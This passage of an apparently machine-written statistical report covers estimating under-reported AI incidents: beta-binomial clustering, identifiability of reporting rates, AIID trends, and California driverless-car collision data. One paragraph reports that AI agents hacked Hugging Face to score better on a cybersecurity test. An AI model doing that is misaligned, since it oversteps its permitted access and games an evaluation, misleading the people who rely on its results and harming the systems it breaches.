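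0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 96% with 100 records, and 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 33% with 2 records.

The estimate for the well-documented type falls only slightly, from 2 times the average to 1.95. The estimate for the type with only two records drops to 1.26 times the average, because so few records could easily be due to chance.

Pooling makes sense only among strata whose reporting rates the analyst has no reason to rank beforehand. A driverless car that hits a cyclist has witnesses, but an applicant turned down by a credit-scoring model usually does not know that anything went wrong. Pulling the two reporting rates towards a common average would make the estimate too low for crashes and too high for credit refusals. It is better to group harms by visibility and give each group its own average. Because the counts identify only the product πλ, estimates of how π differs between groups have to come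 mainly from covariates and expert judgement.

### When one scandal exposes many cases

The binomial line assumes that each incident gets into the database independently of the others, which is often untrue. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to do better on a cybersecurity test. In the weeks that followed, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed a string of other episodes, including a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands more. Many of these happened in internal tests, and most had caused no known harm, so they would not all count as AI incidents. Still, the disclosures came in a burst, while people were looking for similar episodes.

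The harms themselves can also cluster. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a single product can generate many incidents. The negative binomial allows for this kind of clustering, but not for a scandal that leads to more of the existing harm being reported.

The remedy for clustered reporting is to let the reporting rate itself vary at random. The analyst replaces the fixed π with a rate p that every incident in the stratum shares, and gives p a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1:

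p ~ Beta(πκ, (1 − π)κ)

z given y and p ~ Binomial(y, p)

The average of p is still π, and a smaller κ means that p varies more. The recorded count given y is then beta-binomial, with mean yπ and variance

yπ(1 − π) × [1 + (y − 1)ρ], where ρ = 1 / (κ + 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between the recording of any two incidents in the stratum. With 1,000 true incidents and an average reporting rate of 5%, the expected number of records is 50. The standard deviation of that number is 7 if recording is independent, but 23 if ρ is only 0.01. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would greatly overstate the precision of an estimate based on 50 records.

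*Bayesian imputation of COVID-19 positive test counts for nowcasting under reporting lag* (2021) used a binomial with a beta prior in this way for test results that were still arriving. According to Brennan and colleagues, a 1985 paper by Schmittlein and others had already combined a beta distribution for π with a gamma distribution for λ, which covers both kinds of clustering.

The two kinds of clustering shift the estimate in opposite directions. The table shows the expected number of unrecorded frauds in the voice-clone example, with λ = 10 and an average reporting rate of 0.3. The negative binomial column uses θ = 2, and the beta-binomial column uses κ = 10.

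| Records found | Poisson and binomial | Harms cluster (negative binomial) | Reports cluster (beta-binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 7 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 7 | 16.8 | 4.7 |

Ten records are many more than the expected three. If harms cluster, the year probably had unusually many frauds, and about 17 more are still hidden. If reports cluster, a larger share of the frauds than usual was probably reported, and fewer than 5 are still hidden. The count alone cannot show which happened, so the analyst has to read the records. If most of them came from a lawsuit, a leak or a newspaper investigation, that suggests clustered reporting. The analyst can then add a covariate marking the burst to the model for π.

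*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed that the AIID file repeat events as numbered "variants" of the first incident with similar causes. If editors did this consistently, analysts could see how large each cluster of similar incidents is.

In a model with one count per stratum, a random effect on the log-odds of π serves nearly the same purpose as the beta distribution. At a reporting rate of 5%, a ρ of 0.01 corresponds to a random effect with a standard deviation of about 0.46. Stoner and colleagues included such an effect for every region and year, so an analyst who follows them does not also need the beta-binomial.

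### Strata without any records

The model still gives an estimate for a stratum with no records. *Abundance and distribution patterns of cetaceans and their overlap with vessel traffic* uses this property of a related model to estimate numbers of whale and dolphin groups off Chile, including in stretches of sea where observers saw none.

Suppose an analyst estimates 50 incidents of some harm from exposure and the rates in similar strata, and expects the database to catch 2% of them. The expected number of records is 1, and the probability of finding none is e^(−1), or 37%, so an empty stratum is unsurprising. Under the Poisson model, the analyst should still expect 49 unrecorded incidents. Under the negative binomial model with θ = 2, the lack of records is mild evidence that fewer incidents occurred than estimated, and the expected number of unrecorded incidents falls to 33.

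Even if the analyst starts with no knowledge of the incident rate λ, zero records can still give an upper limit on it. With a flat prior on the expected number of records, there is a 95% probability that this number is below 3. If the reporting rate is known to be 1%, there is therefore a 95% probability that λ is below 300. If the reporting rate is 0.01%, the limit rises to 30,000, which rules out very little.

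Analysts who build their list of strata from the database will miss strata with no reported incidents, and so will overestimate the average incident rate. They should write the list beforehand, using the types of harm and the years in the specification. The list should exclude combinations where the harm could not have happened, such as voice-clone fraud before the tools existed. The study of whales and dolphins handles places that might hold no animals by giving each place an extra probability that its true count is zero. For AI, it is usually simpler to leave out strata with no exposure.

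### Tuberculosis in Brazil

Brazilian law requires tuberculosis cases to be reported, but the national system misses some of them. Stoner and colleagues used the number of cases recorded in each of 557 small regions, which together cover the country, for each year from 2012 to 2014. Any of these 1,671 counts could be too low.

The model for λ used population as the exposure, and its covariates were unemployment, the number of people per room in homes, and the urban and indigenous shares of the population. Each region also had two random effects. One was independent of other regions, and the other tied the region to its neighbours because tuberculosis rates form broad geographical patterns. The model for π had one covariate, the share of cases in which treatment began within a day, as a sign of how well-resourced the local surveillance programme was. A random effect allowed for whatever this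 measure missed. The prior for the mean reporting rate came from World Health Organization estimates that the system detected between 84% and 91% of cases nationally.

Tuberculosis was more than twice as common in regions with unemployment above 15% as in those below 5%, and the most and least urban regions differed by about as much. Regions where indigenous people made up a larger share of the population also had more tuberculosis. In regions where fewer than 10% of patients started treatment within a day, the reporting rate was about two-thirds of the rate in regions where more than 90% did. The model's estimate of unrecorded cases nationwide was potentially tens of thousands a year.

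It is hard to separate how often cases occur from how often they are recorded. Estimated tuberculosis rates fell in the regions with the most crowded housing, where a doctor would expect them to be high. Stoner and colleagues suggest that those regions may have more unrecorded cases than the model picked up. A low estimate of AI harms among people who do not speak English, for example, could also mean that the model missed unrecorded cases.

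The model fitted the recorded counts, z, well, and its 95% prediction intervals contained 99.6% of them. The study could not check the model's estimates of the true counts, y, because nobody had complete counts for the small regions.

The tuberculosis study is a precedent for the method, but its estimate was easier to make because it had over a thousand counts, reporting was legally required, and the reporting rate was near 90%. If the true reporting rate for tuberculosis was 87% but the model used 90%, the estimated total would be about 3% too low. For a kind of AI incident with a reporting rate of 1%, using 4% would make the estimated total a quarter of the true one.

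### Fitting the model

Analysts usually fit such models by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that produces thousands of random draws of the unknown quantities in proportion to their posterior probability. The obvious approach is to draw λ, π and every true count y together. Stoner and colleagues advise against it, because y is closely tied to both rates and the draws then explore the possibilities very slowly. It is much faster to remove y from the equations first and put it back at the end:

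1. Draw the α's, the β's and the random effects using only z ~ Poisson(πλ), or the negative binomial with mean πλ and dispersion θ.
2. For each draw, calculate λ and π in every stratum.
3. Draw the unrecorded count u from Poisson((1 − π)λ), or from its negative binomial counterpart, and add z to get y.

This also avoids a problem that Dennis and colleagues describe. Software that sums probabilities over possible true counts has to stop at some maximum, and if that maximum is too low, the estimate will be too low as well. A default maximum is especially likely to be too low when a single record may represent a thousand incidents.

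Sampling α0 and β0 takes special care because raising one and lowering the other leaves the expected number of records almost unchanged. Stoner and colleagues used NIMBLE, an add-on for the statistics program R, with a sampling method designed for strongly correlated quantities. Even so, they ran four chains of 800,000 steps each and discarded the first half of each.

Stoner and colleagues' priors for the covariate effects would be too loose for AI data. They used normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10, but an effect of +10 on the log-odds would raise a reporting rate from 1% to 99.6%. Their data included over a thousand counts, which could rule out most such values, but a few dozen strata of AI incidents might not. If the covariates are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, a prior standard deviation of 1 is a more sensible starting point. For α0, they simulated totals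 from the prior alone and chose a prior that made more than a million tuberculosis cases unlikely. An analyst of AI incidents can do the same, using the number of people who use the system as the threshold.

To get a total for several strata, the analyst should add the true counts within each draw and take the interval of the sums. All strata share β0, so if it is too high, every estimate is too low, and the errors do not cancel. Combining the strata's separate intervals as if they were independent would make the total look more certain than it is.

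## What the recorded counts can and cannot determine

A larger database would not correct an error in β0. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it uniquely, and recorded counts alone identify only the product πλ. Learning anything more requires outside assumptions, and some questions about AI harm depend on those assumptions much more than others do.

### Why more records do not reveal the reporting rate

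A stratum with 1,000 expected incidents (λ) and a reporting rate (π) of 5% has the same Poisson distribution of records, with mean πλ = 50, as one with 100 expected incidents and a rate of 50%, so no recorded count is evidence for one over the other.

A short proof shows how little the analyst learns. Suppose the analyst has a prior p(π) for the reporting rate and no knowledge of the incident rate. A common way to express ignorance of a positive quantity is a prior proportional to 1/λ, which gives the range from 10 to 100 the same weight as the range from 100 to 1,000. (It is equivalent to a flat prior on log λ.) With ∝ for "is proportional to", Bayes' rule gives

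P(π, λ given z) ∝ p(π) × (1/λ) × e^(−πλ) (πλ)^z

To get the posterior for π alone, the analyst integrates over every possible λ:

P(π given z) ∝ p(π) × ∫ e^(−πλ) (πλ)^z dλ/λ

Now let m = πλ, the expected number of records. For any fixed π, dλ/λ equals dm/m, so the integral becomes

∫ e^(−m) m^(z−1) dm = (z − 1)!

This result does not contain π, so it multiplies every value of p(π) by the same number, and the posterior for π equals the prior for any z ≥ 1. When z = 0, the integral is infinite and this prior gives no usable posterior. The same substitution works for any number of strata that share one reporting rate.

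Suppose an analyst's prior for β0 is normal with mean −3 and standard deviation 1. The 95% range for the reporting rate is then 0.7% to 26%. Ignoring chance variation, 35 records imply a true count between about 130 and 5,000. If the database held 3,500 records, the range would be 13,000 to 500,000. The top of the range is about 37 times the bottom in both cases.

A vague prior does not avoid the problem. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) applies the same Poisson and binomial equations to assaults reported to US colleges. It cites a 1998 proof by Moreno and Girón that a uniform prior on the reporting rate, combined with a standard uninformative prior on λ, makes the expected true count infinite. The uniform prior leaves too much weight on reporting rates close to zero, where each record represents a huge number of incidents.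 A wide normal prior on β0 can be just as misleading. With mean 0 and standard deviation 10, it puts 65% of its weight on reporting rates below 1% or above 99%, which few people would believe.

An analyst who knows something about λ can do better, because a prior on one rate then limits the other. Suppose the analyst expects 1,000 incidents and a reporting rate of 2%, each with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. These guesses imply about 20 records, but the database holds 80. Because the guesses are equally uncertain, Bayes' rule splits the extra factor of four evenly, doubling the central estimates to 2,000 incidents and a rate of 4%. If the standard deviation for incidents were 0.5 instead, the same 80 records would give estimates of about 1,320 incidents and a rate of 6%. The estimates differ only because the analyst is more confident in the guess about incidents. A posterior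 for π that differs from its prior therefore does not show that the data determine the reporting rate.

Bradshaw and Blei show this in a simulation. As they added observations, the posterior for the product πλ narrowed towards a single value. The posterior for π stopped narrowing at a width set by the priors, and it was not necessarily centred on the true value of π.

### When covariates help

Covariates help because they allow comparisons between strata. If two years have the same number of harms but the press pays more attention in the second, the increase in records shows how strongly attention affects reporting. Bradshaw and Blei found in simulations that extra data reduced uncertainty about such effects more than uncertainty about the intercepts, α0 and β0.

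In principle, a covariate such as attention can also reveal the overall level of reporting, because a reporting rate cannot exceed 100%. More attention can add few records if 90% of incidents are already on record, but many if only 10% are. How the effect of attention levels off is therefore evidence about β0.

Even then, a second solution may fit equally well. Papadopoulos and Santos Silva (2008), in *Identification issues in models for underreported counts*, point out that every model of this kind has a mirror image. Replace the reporting rate π with 1 − π, and replace the incident rate λ with λπ/(1 − π). The expected number of records does not change:

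[λπ / (1 − π)] × (1 − π) = λπ

A stratum with 1,000 expected incidents and a 5% reporting rate becomes one with about 53 expected incidents and a 95% reporting rate. This replacement works in every stratum at once and keeps the form of both equations, because π/(1 − π) is e^(β0 + β1w1 + …). After the replacement, all the β's change sign, so a covariate that raised reporting now lowers it.

The analyst can rule out the mirror image in two ways:

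- Know the sign of at least one nonzero coefficient in the equation for π.
- Know the value of at least one coefficient in the equation for λ. The usual case is a covariate that affects reporting but has no effect on how much harm occurs, so its coefficient in that equation is zero.

A model can meet the second condition and still fail to rule out the mirror image in practice. Papadopoulos and Santos Silva reanalysed data on 1,962 male workers in Germany, in which job changes are the "recorded" part of all job offers. The model assumed that being single affects whether a man accepts an offer but not how many he gets. This should have excluded the mirror image, but the effect of being single was too small. In one solution, education reduces the number of offers and makes men more likely to accept them, while in the other it does the reverse. The two solutions fit the data almost equally well,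 with log-likelihoods of −2,039.35 and −2,039.13. Someone who had found only one would have had no reason to suspect the other, so an analyst who uses MCMC should start some chains from the mirror image.

The same problem affects other non-negative data. *Identification issues in some double-index models for non-negative data* (Papadopoulos and Santos Silva, 2012) illustrates it with medical expenditures. The negative binomial model with a constant θ does not solve it, since that model needs the same two conditions. A different version, in which the true counts have the same variance-to-mean ratio everywhere, can separate the two solutions because recorded counts then vary more, relative to their mean, in better-reported strata. But the answer then depends on an assumption about variances that the analyst cannot check independently.

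For AI incidents, the sign condition is easy to meet. Few people would dispute that press attention raises the reporting rate, or that databases miss more than half of most kinds of harm. Either assumption rules out the mirror image, but neither helps distinguish a reporting rate of 5% from one of 0.5%.

Estimates can also be very imprecise when the model is identified. Brennan and colleagues studied a simple model with one covariate for λ, a separate one for π, and no intercepts. They proved that any unbiased estimate of the reporting covariate's effect, β1, must satisfy

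variance of the estimate ≥ 2β1² / (expected total true count)

The standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to the effect itself, so a stronger effect is no easier to distinguish from zero.

They then simulated 50 data points 5,000 times for each of a range of effects between −5 and 5. The 95% interval for the estimate included zero however strong the true effect was, so an analyst could not have told whether the covariate raised or lowered reporting. The simulations had an expected total of about 82 true incidents, and for that total the formula gives a standard deviation of at least 16% of β1. A 95% interval includes zero only if the standard deviation is at least 51% of the estimate, so the simulated uncertainty was more than three times the theoretical minimum. A real analysis would be harder, because this model had no intercepts and so assumed a 50% reporting rate when the covariate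 is at its average, which is the rate an analyst of AI incidents most needs to find out.

In another simulation, Brennan and colleagues tried three remedies: limiting π to between 20% and 80%, pulling it towards 50%, and restricting the shape of the covariates' effects. All three improved the estimates of λ and π, and pulling π towards 50% helped most. But the model without them matched the expected number of records just as well, so a good fit to the recorded counts is no evidence that either estimate is right.

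### Covariates in the wrong equation

These remedies assume that the analyst has put each covariate in the correct equation. When Stoner and colleagues swapped the covariates, they got worse estimates than with none, even though the prior for β0 was centred exactly on the true value. A weak covariate in the correct equation did far less damage. Replacing the true reporting covariate with increasingly poor substitutes made the estimates less precise, but there was little sign of bias.

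Media attention could belong in the equation for λ or the equation for π. Abraham and colleagues linked an increase of one standard deviation in deepfake searches to 1.88 times as many records. The true number of incidents rose by 88% if attention belongs only in the equation for λ, but did not change if it belongs only in the equation for π. At low reporting rates, both versions fit the counts almost equally well.

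The analyst could instead include attention in both equations and set a prior on how its effect divides between them. If harm accounted for a third of the effect on the log scale, a factor of 1.88 would split into 1.23 times as much harm and 1.52 times the reporting rate. The data cannot determine that share, so the analyst would state the assumption, vary it, and publish how much the result changed.

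The use of AI systems raises similar difficulties. More use creates more opportunities for harm, but it can also raise the reporting rate, because more victims recognise that AI was involved, or lower it, because journalists lose interest in a familiar kind of story. Fixing the coefficient of log exposure at 1, as recommended for driverless cars, satisfies the second of Papadopoulos and Santos Silva's conditions. If use doubles and records rise by only 62%, for instance, the estimated reporting rate falls by 19%. This estimate assumes that each use is as risky as before. Mengesha and colleagues' figures on self-harm conversations suggest that risk per use can fall quickly, and assuming constant risk would then make the improvement look like a fall in reporting.

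The most useful covariates change how many incidents a database records without affecting how many occur. One candidate is a period when a prolific AIID contributor stopped submitting for personal reasons. The resulting drop in records would show how much reporting depends on that person, but not what share of incidents the database was catching before.

Stoner and colleagues suggest leaving out a doubtful covariate. This is often the safest choice, but some ambiguity remains. The model divides any change that the covariates do not explain between the random effects on λ and π, according to the assumed sizes of those effects.

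### Why low reporting rates are the hardest case

Covariates give information about the level of reporting only where the logistic curve bends, and at low rates it barely does. Nobody seems to have worked out what this means for AI incident databases, but it follows from the model's equations in a few lines. With one covariate on each side, the logarithm of the expected number of records is

log(πλ) = α0 + β0 + α1x + β1w − log(1 + e^(β0 + β1w))

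The last term equals log(1 − π), which is about −π when π is small. At a reporting rate of 1%, it changes the expected number of records by 1%. Everywhere else in the formula, α0 and β0 appear only as a sum. Adding 2.3 to α0 and subtracting 2.3 from β0 therefore makes the true count ten times larger but leaves the expected number of records almost unchanged.

In the table's invented example, three strata have the same incident rate but different levels of press attention. Each step up in attention doubles the odds that an incident gets into the database. The middle stratum has an expected 100 records in every row.

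| Reporting rate at medium attention | True count in each stratum | Expected records, low attention | Expected records, medium attention | Expected records, high attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 67 | 100 | 133 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 53 | 100 | 182 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 50.3 | 100 | 198.0 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 50.03 | 100 | 199.8 |

The first two rows look different from each other. In the last two, one row has ten times as many true incidents as the other, but they differ by less than two records in the high-attention stratum, where chance alone produces a standard deviation of 14.

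In practice the analyst also has to estimate the effect of attention, which leaves only the slight curve in the relationship as evidence of the rate. Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 10% at two standard errors would require about 4,800 records in the middle stratum. Distinguishing 1% from 0.1% would require about 1.3 million, but the whole AIID held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. Even with enough records, the result would be meaningful only if the logistic curve were correct to within a fraction of a percent. Analysts use that curve because it is convenient, and nobody has a reason to believe it is that accurate.

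Ecologists have reached a closely related conclusion about surveys that visit each site only once. *Estimates from non-replicated population surveys rely on critical assumptions* (2015) shows that covariates cannot identify detection probabilities if the equations for abundance and detection both use a logarithm, and a logistic curve comes close to this at low rates. Other curves make an estimate possible, but in simulations the estimates varied widely and were sensitive to the choice of curve.

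A simulation by Stoner and colleagues seems more encouraging. They used 100 areas with a true β0 of 0 (a reporting rate of 50%) and deliberately gave the model a prior that was too high, centred on 0.6 (about 65%). The posterior moved towards the truth, even though the model had only an imperfect substitute for the real reporting covariate. They concluded that the model does not depend wholly on an accurate prior, at least in an idealised setting. But reporting rates in the simulation ranged from about 12% to 88%, where the curve bends noticeably, so the result gives no reason to expect a similar correction when the reporting rate is 1%.

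### Clues in the pattern of the counts

Ecologists can estimate detection rates without covariates if they count the same animals several times. *N-Mixture Models for Estimating Population Size from Spatially Replicated Counts* (Royle, 2004) introduced a widely used family of models for such surveys. If a site has 10 animals and observers see each with probability π = 0.3, the counts average 3 and have a variance of 2.1. With 300 animals and π = 0.01, the average is still 3, but the variance is 2.97. The ratio of variance to mean is 1 − π, so ecologists can estimate π from the repeated counts.

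Incident databases don't provide independent repeat counts, because no one records the same year's incidents again from scratch. The AIID and AIM can't serve as two such counts, since both rely largely on journalism. Even with independent repeats, low detection rates would be hard to distinguish. Rates of 1% and 0.1% give variance-to-mean ratios of 0.99 and 0.999, and telling them apart would take roughly 100,000 repeat counts.

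These methods are also fragile. In *On the robustness of N‐mixture models*, Link, Schofield and colleagues (2018) found that small violations of the assumptions, such as double counting, changes in the population between visits, or changes in detection, can cause large biases, and that tests of fit are unlikely to catch them. For example, suppose that observers see 10% of animals and count 5% of those twice. The double counting raises the variance-to-mean ratio from 0.90 to 0.99. An analyst who ignored it would conclude that observers see only 1% of the animals, and would overestimate the population by a factor of about 11. Similarly, when Bradshaw and Blei simulated slightly correlated reports, a model that assumed independence tended to overestimate the true counts.

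The timing of recorded cases may also help to identify the reporting rate. If one case of a disease leads to others, months with many cases will tend to follow one another. Under-reporting weakens this pattern, because the recorded cases are a random selection. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, analyse a model in which the expected number of new cases is a constant plus a multiple, φ, of the previous period's cases. In this model, the mean and variance of the recorded counts, together with the correlation between successive counts, are enough to identify the constant, φ and the reporting rate. Stoner and colleagues' model cannot use timing in this way, because it does not connect the true count in one period to the next.

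Some AI harms may spread in this way, since a successful deepfake scam can inspire imitators. But the correlation between successive recorded counts weakens as the reporting rate falls. In one of Slater and Bebeziqi's examples, φ is 0.8 and the constant is 5, so the correlation between successive true counts is 0.8. Their formula gives a correlation between recorded counts of 0.52 if the reporting rate is 40%, but only 0.02 if it is 1%. Distinguishing 0.02 from zero would take about 8,400 months of data.

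Press attention also persists from month to month, which could produce the same correlation without any imitation. Slater and Bebeziqi note that identification can fail if the counts follow a negative binomial distribution instead of a Poisson, and the negative binomial fits the monthly deepfake counts better. They add that identification may become possible again if several regions share the same dispersion parameter. Experts can discuss an assumption about reporting, but probably not the assumption about dispersion that would replace it.

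In *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data*, Barker, Schofield and colleagues (2018) advise ecologists who need absolute numbers to collect extra data on detection. They consider ordinary Poisson regression sufficient for relative numbers, with covariates to account for differences in detection. The same distinction applies to AI incidents, where estimating a trend requires less outside information than estimating a total.

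### The rise from 233 to 362

Stanford HAI reports 233 incidents in the AIID for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of about 55%. If the reporting rate was the same in both years, whether 5% or 0.05%, it cancels out of the ratio, and the true number of incidents also grew by about 55%.

If the reporting rate rose from 5% to 7.8%, however, there was no growth at all. Both years then had about 4,660 true incidents. An increase of 2.8 percentage points sounds small, but it is the relative change that matters. In general,

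true growth = recorded growth / growth in the reporting rate

The analyst therefore needs a prior for the ratio of the two reporting rates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The 2025 rate is then probably between 0.56 and 1.8 times the 2024 rate. The calculation has four steps:

1. The logarithm of recorded growth is ln(362/233) = 0.44.
2. Chance variation in the two counts adds a variance of about 1/233 + 1/362 = 0.007.
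3. Uncertainty about reporting adds 0.3² = 0.09. The total is 0.097, so the standard deviation is 0.31.
4. The 95% interval for the logarithm of true growth is 0.44 ± 1.96 × 0.31, which corresponds to growth factors between about 0.84 and 2.9.

The data are compatible with anything from a 16% fall to almost a tripling. If the analyst had treated the reporting rate as constant, the interval would have been a rise of 32% to 83%. Uncertainty about the reporting rate accounts for more than 90% of the variance, so extra records would hardly narrow the range.

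This prior gives a 92% probability that the true number of incidents rose. But it treats a rise and a fall in reporting as equally likely, and Atherton's remark about greater media scrutiny suggests that a rise is more likely. If the analyst's best guess is a 20% rise in the reporting rate, the interval becomes 0.70 to 2.4, and the probability of a real increase drops to 80%.

An interval for the whole database can also mislead if the mix of harms changes, as in the earlier example of severe and minor chatbot cases. Changes in reporting are easier to judge for one type of harm, so the analyst should calculate trends by type first.

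Bradshaw and Blei's study of US colleges shows how much such a conclusion can depend on the priors. The number of assaults reported at 1,973 institutions rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while the student population stayed about the same. Their model estimated that the reporting rate rose from 17.3% to 24.2%, and that the true number of assaults per 1,000 people stayed between 2.6 and 2.8. They concluded that better reporting was the more likely explanation for the increase.

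However, their priors already favoured that answer. For unexplained year-to-year changes at a given college, they used a standard deviation of 0.5 for the log-odds of reporting but only 0.1 for the logarithm of the incident rate. At a reporting rate of about 20%, 0.5 on the log-odds scale is roughly 0.4 on the log scale, so the reporting term has 16 times the variance of the incident term. The model therefore attributes most unexplained change to reporting. Yet the national crime survey that informed their priors estimated that sexual assaults rose from 1.1 to 2.7 per 1,000 people aged 12 and over in the same four years.

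Their conclusion held when they cut the assumed reporting rate by up to 75%. But that test changed the level of reporting, which largely cancels out when estimating a trend. A more relevant test would have been to set the two yearly standard deviations equal. Analysts estimating a trend in AI incidents should run both tests.

### What each kind of question requires

An analyst has to know how reporting rates compare across types of harm to rank them by frequency. Suppose a database holds 60 deepfake frauds and 20 wrongful credit refusals. Frauds are more common only if their reporting rate is less than three times that of refusals. The fraud rate could easily be higher than that, because fraud victims are far more likely to notice the harm.

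Rankings of harm types are often less certain than trends, because the reporting rate for one type may change by a fifth in a year, while the rates for two types can differ by a factor of 100. If the natural logarithm of the ratio between two rates has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 95% range for the ratio is about 1/7 to 7. The order of two types would then be reasonably secure only if their recorded counts differed by more than a factor of seven.

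If the records are clean, their count gives a lower bound on the true number of incidents without an estimate of the reporting rate. The analyst can raise this bound by setting a ceiling on the reporting rate. If experts agree that the database catches at most 20% of incidents, 362 records imply at least about 1,800 incidents, apart from chance variation. People may find it much easier to agree on a ceiling than on a best estimate.

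The table lists the assumption behind each kind of result. The reporting rates in the examples are invented.

| Target | What the analyst has to assume | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of incidents | The level of the reporting rate in each stratum | 362 records imply 7,240 incidents at a rate of 5%, and 72,400 at 0.5% |
| Trend | How much the reporting rate changed between the periods | Recorded growth of 55% is compatible with true growth factors from 0.84 to 2.9 |
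| Ranking of harm types | The ratio between the types' reporting rates | With 60 records against 20, the order reverses if the first type's rate is more than three times the second's |
| Lower bound | Every record describes a real, separate incident of the right kind | 362 clean records mean at least 362 incidents |

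## Gathering evidence on the reporting rate

Experts have to estimate the level of the reporting rate because it cannot be calculated from recorded counts. Every panel member should read the same evidence file before giving any numbers, because people more easily remember incidents that made the news.

The file should grade each item by how well it applies to an AI incident database. A rate that covers only some of the six steps to an AIID record, from noticing the harm to the editor's decision, will usually overstate the rate for all six. The grade should also reflect whether researchers found the harms independently of the reports, because otherwise they will have missed the same cases as the database.

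### Driverless cars in California

Nobody seems to have measured the reporting rate of an AI incident database directly. Abraham and colleagues came closest by comparing driverless-car incidents in the AIID with collision reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). State law requires every company that tests driverless cars on public roads to report a collision within ten days, and penalizes companies that don't.

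Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AIID recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, and the DMV received 0 to 22 reports. (The study counts this as 85 months, but the dates span only 74.) The two monthly series were weakly correlated (r = 0.123). Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised the correlation to 0.199, but no shift of up to six months in either direction gave a statistically significant result.

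The team also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once from the AIID and once from the DMV reports. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

This kappa is less damning than it looks. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and those months fell in a phase that contained no DMV months. They therefore could not match, which limited kappa to about 0.40. That many empty months is also unsurprising, since a Poisson count with a mean of 0.6 is zero 55% of the time.

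The two records moved in opposite directions after October 2023, when a driverless taxi run by Cruise reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise suspended its operations, and its collision reports to the DMV fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. AIID incidents rose slightly over the following months because the press was writing about driverless cars.

The study's appendix gives a total of 793 DMV reports, apparently for the same period. It counts 39 AIID incidents between December 2020 and November 2024, and 75 between July 2014 and February 2025, but gives no AIID total for exactly the period of the DMV reports. That total must lie between 39 and 75, so the AIID held 5% to 9% as many incidents as the DMV had reports.

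That ratio is not a clean reporting rate, for several reasons:

- **Geography.** The DMV reports cover California, but the AIID accepts incidents from anywhere.
- **Definitions.** The AIID includes near misses and software faults. It also includes Teslas under human supervision, which Abraham and colleagues do not regard as autonomous. Of the three incidents with the highest severity rating among the 75, one concerned the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another concerned claims that Tesla had misrepresented its software. Neither was a collision that a company would report to the DMV.
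- **Severity.** Companies must report minor scrapes that no newspaper would cover. The ratio therefore averages a very low rate for scrapes with what is probably a high rate for deaths.
- **No record linkage.** Nobody matched individual AIID incidents to individual DMV reports, so the number of collisions that appear in both is unknown.

A national record suggests a lower figure. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the US road-safety regulator recorded 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The AIID's 39 incidents in four years average about 10 a year, or roughly 2% of the 2024 count. This comparison has most of the same problems, and the regulator may also have several reports of the same crash. Still, both records are compatible with a reporting rate of a few percent for collisions of all severities.

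### How low a correlation should be

Even a database that recorded a random sample of collisions would show a low correlation if the sample were small, so a correlation of 0.123 does not prove that the AIID fails to follow real collisions.

Let the true monthly count y have mean μ and variance Dμ, so that D is its variance-to-mean ratio. The database records each event independently with probability π. The correlation between y and the recorded count z then follows in three steps:

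1. For a given y, the expected z is πy. The covariance of y and z is therefore π times the variance of y, or πDμ.
2. The earlier formula for a thinned count makes the variance of z equal to πμ(πD + 1 − π).
3. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives

r = √[πD / (πD + 1 − π)]

The mean cancels out of the correlation. If the true counts are Poisson, D is 1 and the correlation is √π, so a database that records 1% of events has an expected correlation of 0.10 with the true counts.

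| Reporting rate | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Testing whether 0.123 is lower still requires D for the California collisions, which the study does not give. The monthly count averaged about 11 and ranged from 0 to 22, so D would be about 2 if most months were close to the average and about 4 if the counts were spread evenly over the range. At reporting rates of 5% to 9%, the formula then predicts a correlation between 0.31 and 0.53.

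The observed value is well below the predicted range. With 74 independent months, its 95% interval is about −0.11 to 0.34, which includes only the bottom of that range. So the AIID incidents probably do not behave like a random sample of the California collisions.

The mismatch in coverage could explain the gap. Incidents unrelated to California's test cars add variance to z but no covariance with y. Suppose the ratio of totals is 7%, but half of the AIID incidents are unrelated to those cars. The reporting rate is then 3.5%, and the expected correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.19 if D is 2, or from 0.48 to 0.26 if D is 4. Both lower values fit the data. Bursts of press attention, as after the Cruise accident, would reduce the correlation further.

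The analyst also cannot run the formula backwards to get a reporting rate. A correlation of 0.123 would imply a rate of 1.5% if D is 1 and 0.4% if D is 4. A correlation of 0.34, the top of the interval, would imply 12% and 3% respectively. The ratio of totals is better evidence of how high the rate is, despite its faults.

### Reporting rates in other fields

Researchers in medicine, consumer protection and criminal justice have found cases independently and then checked how many had been reported. Their results cover different stages of reporting.

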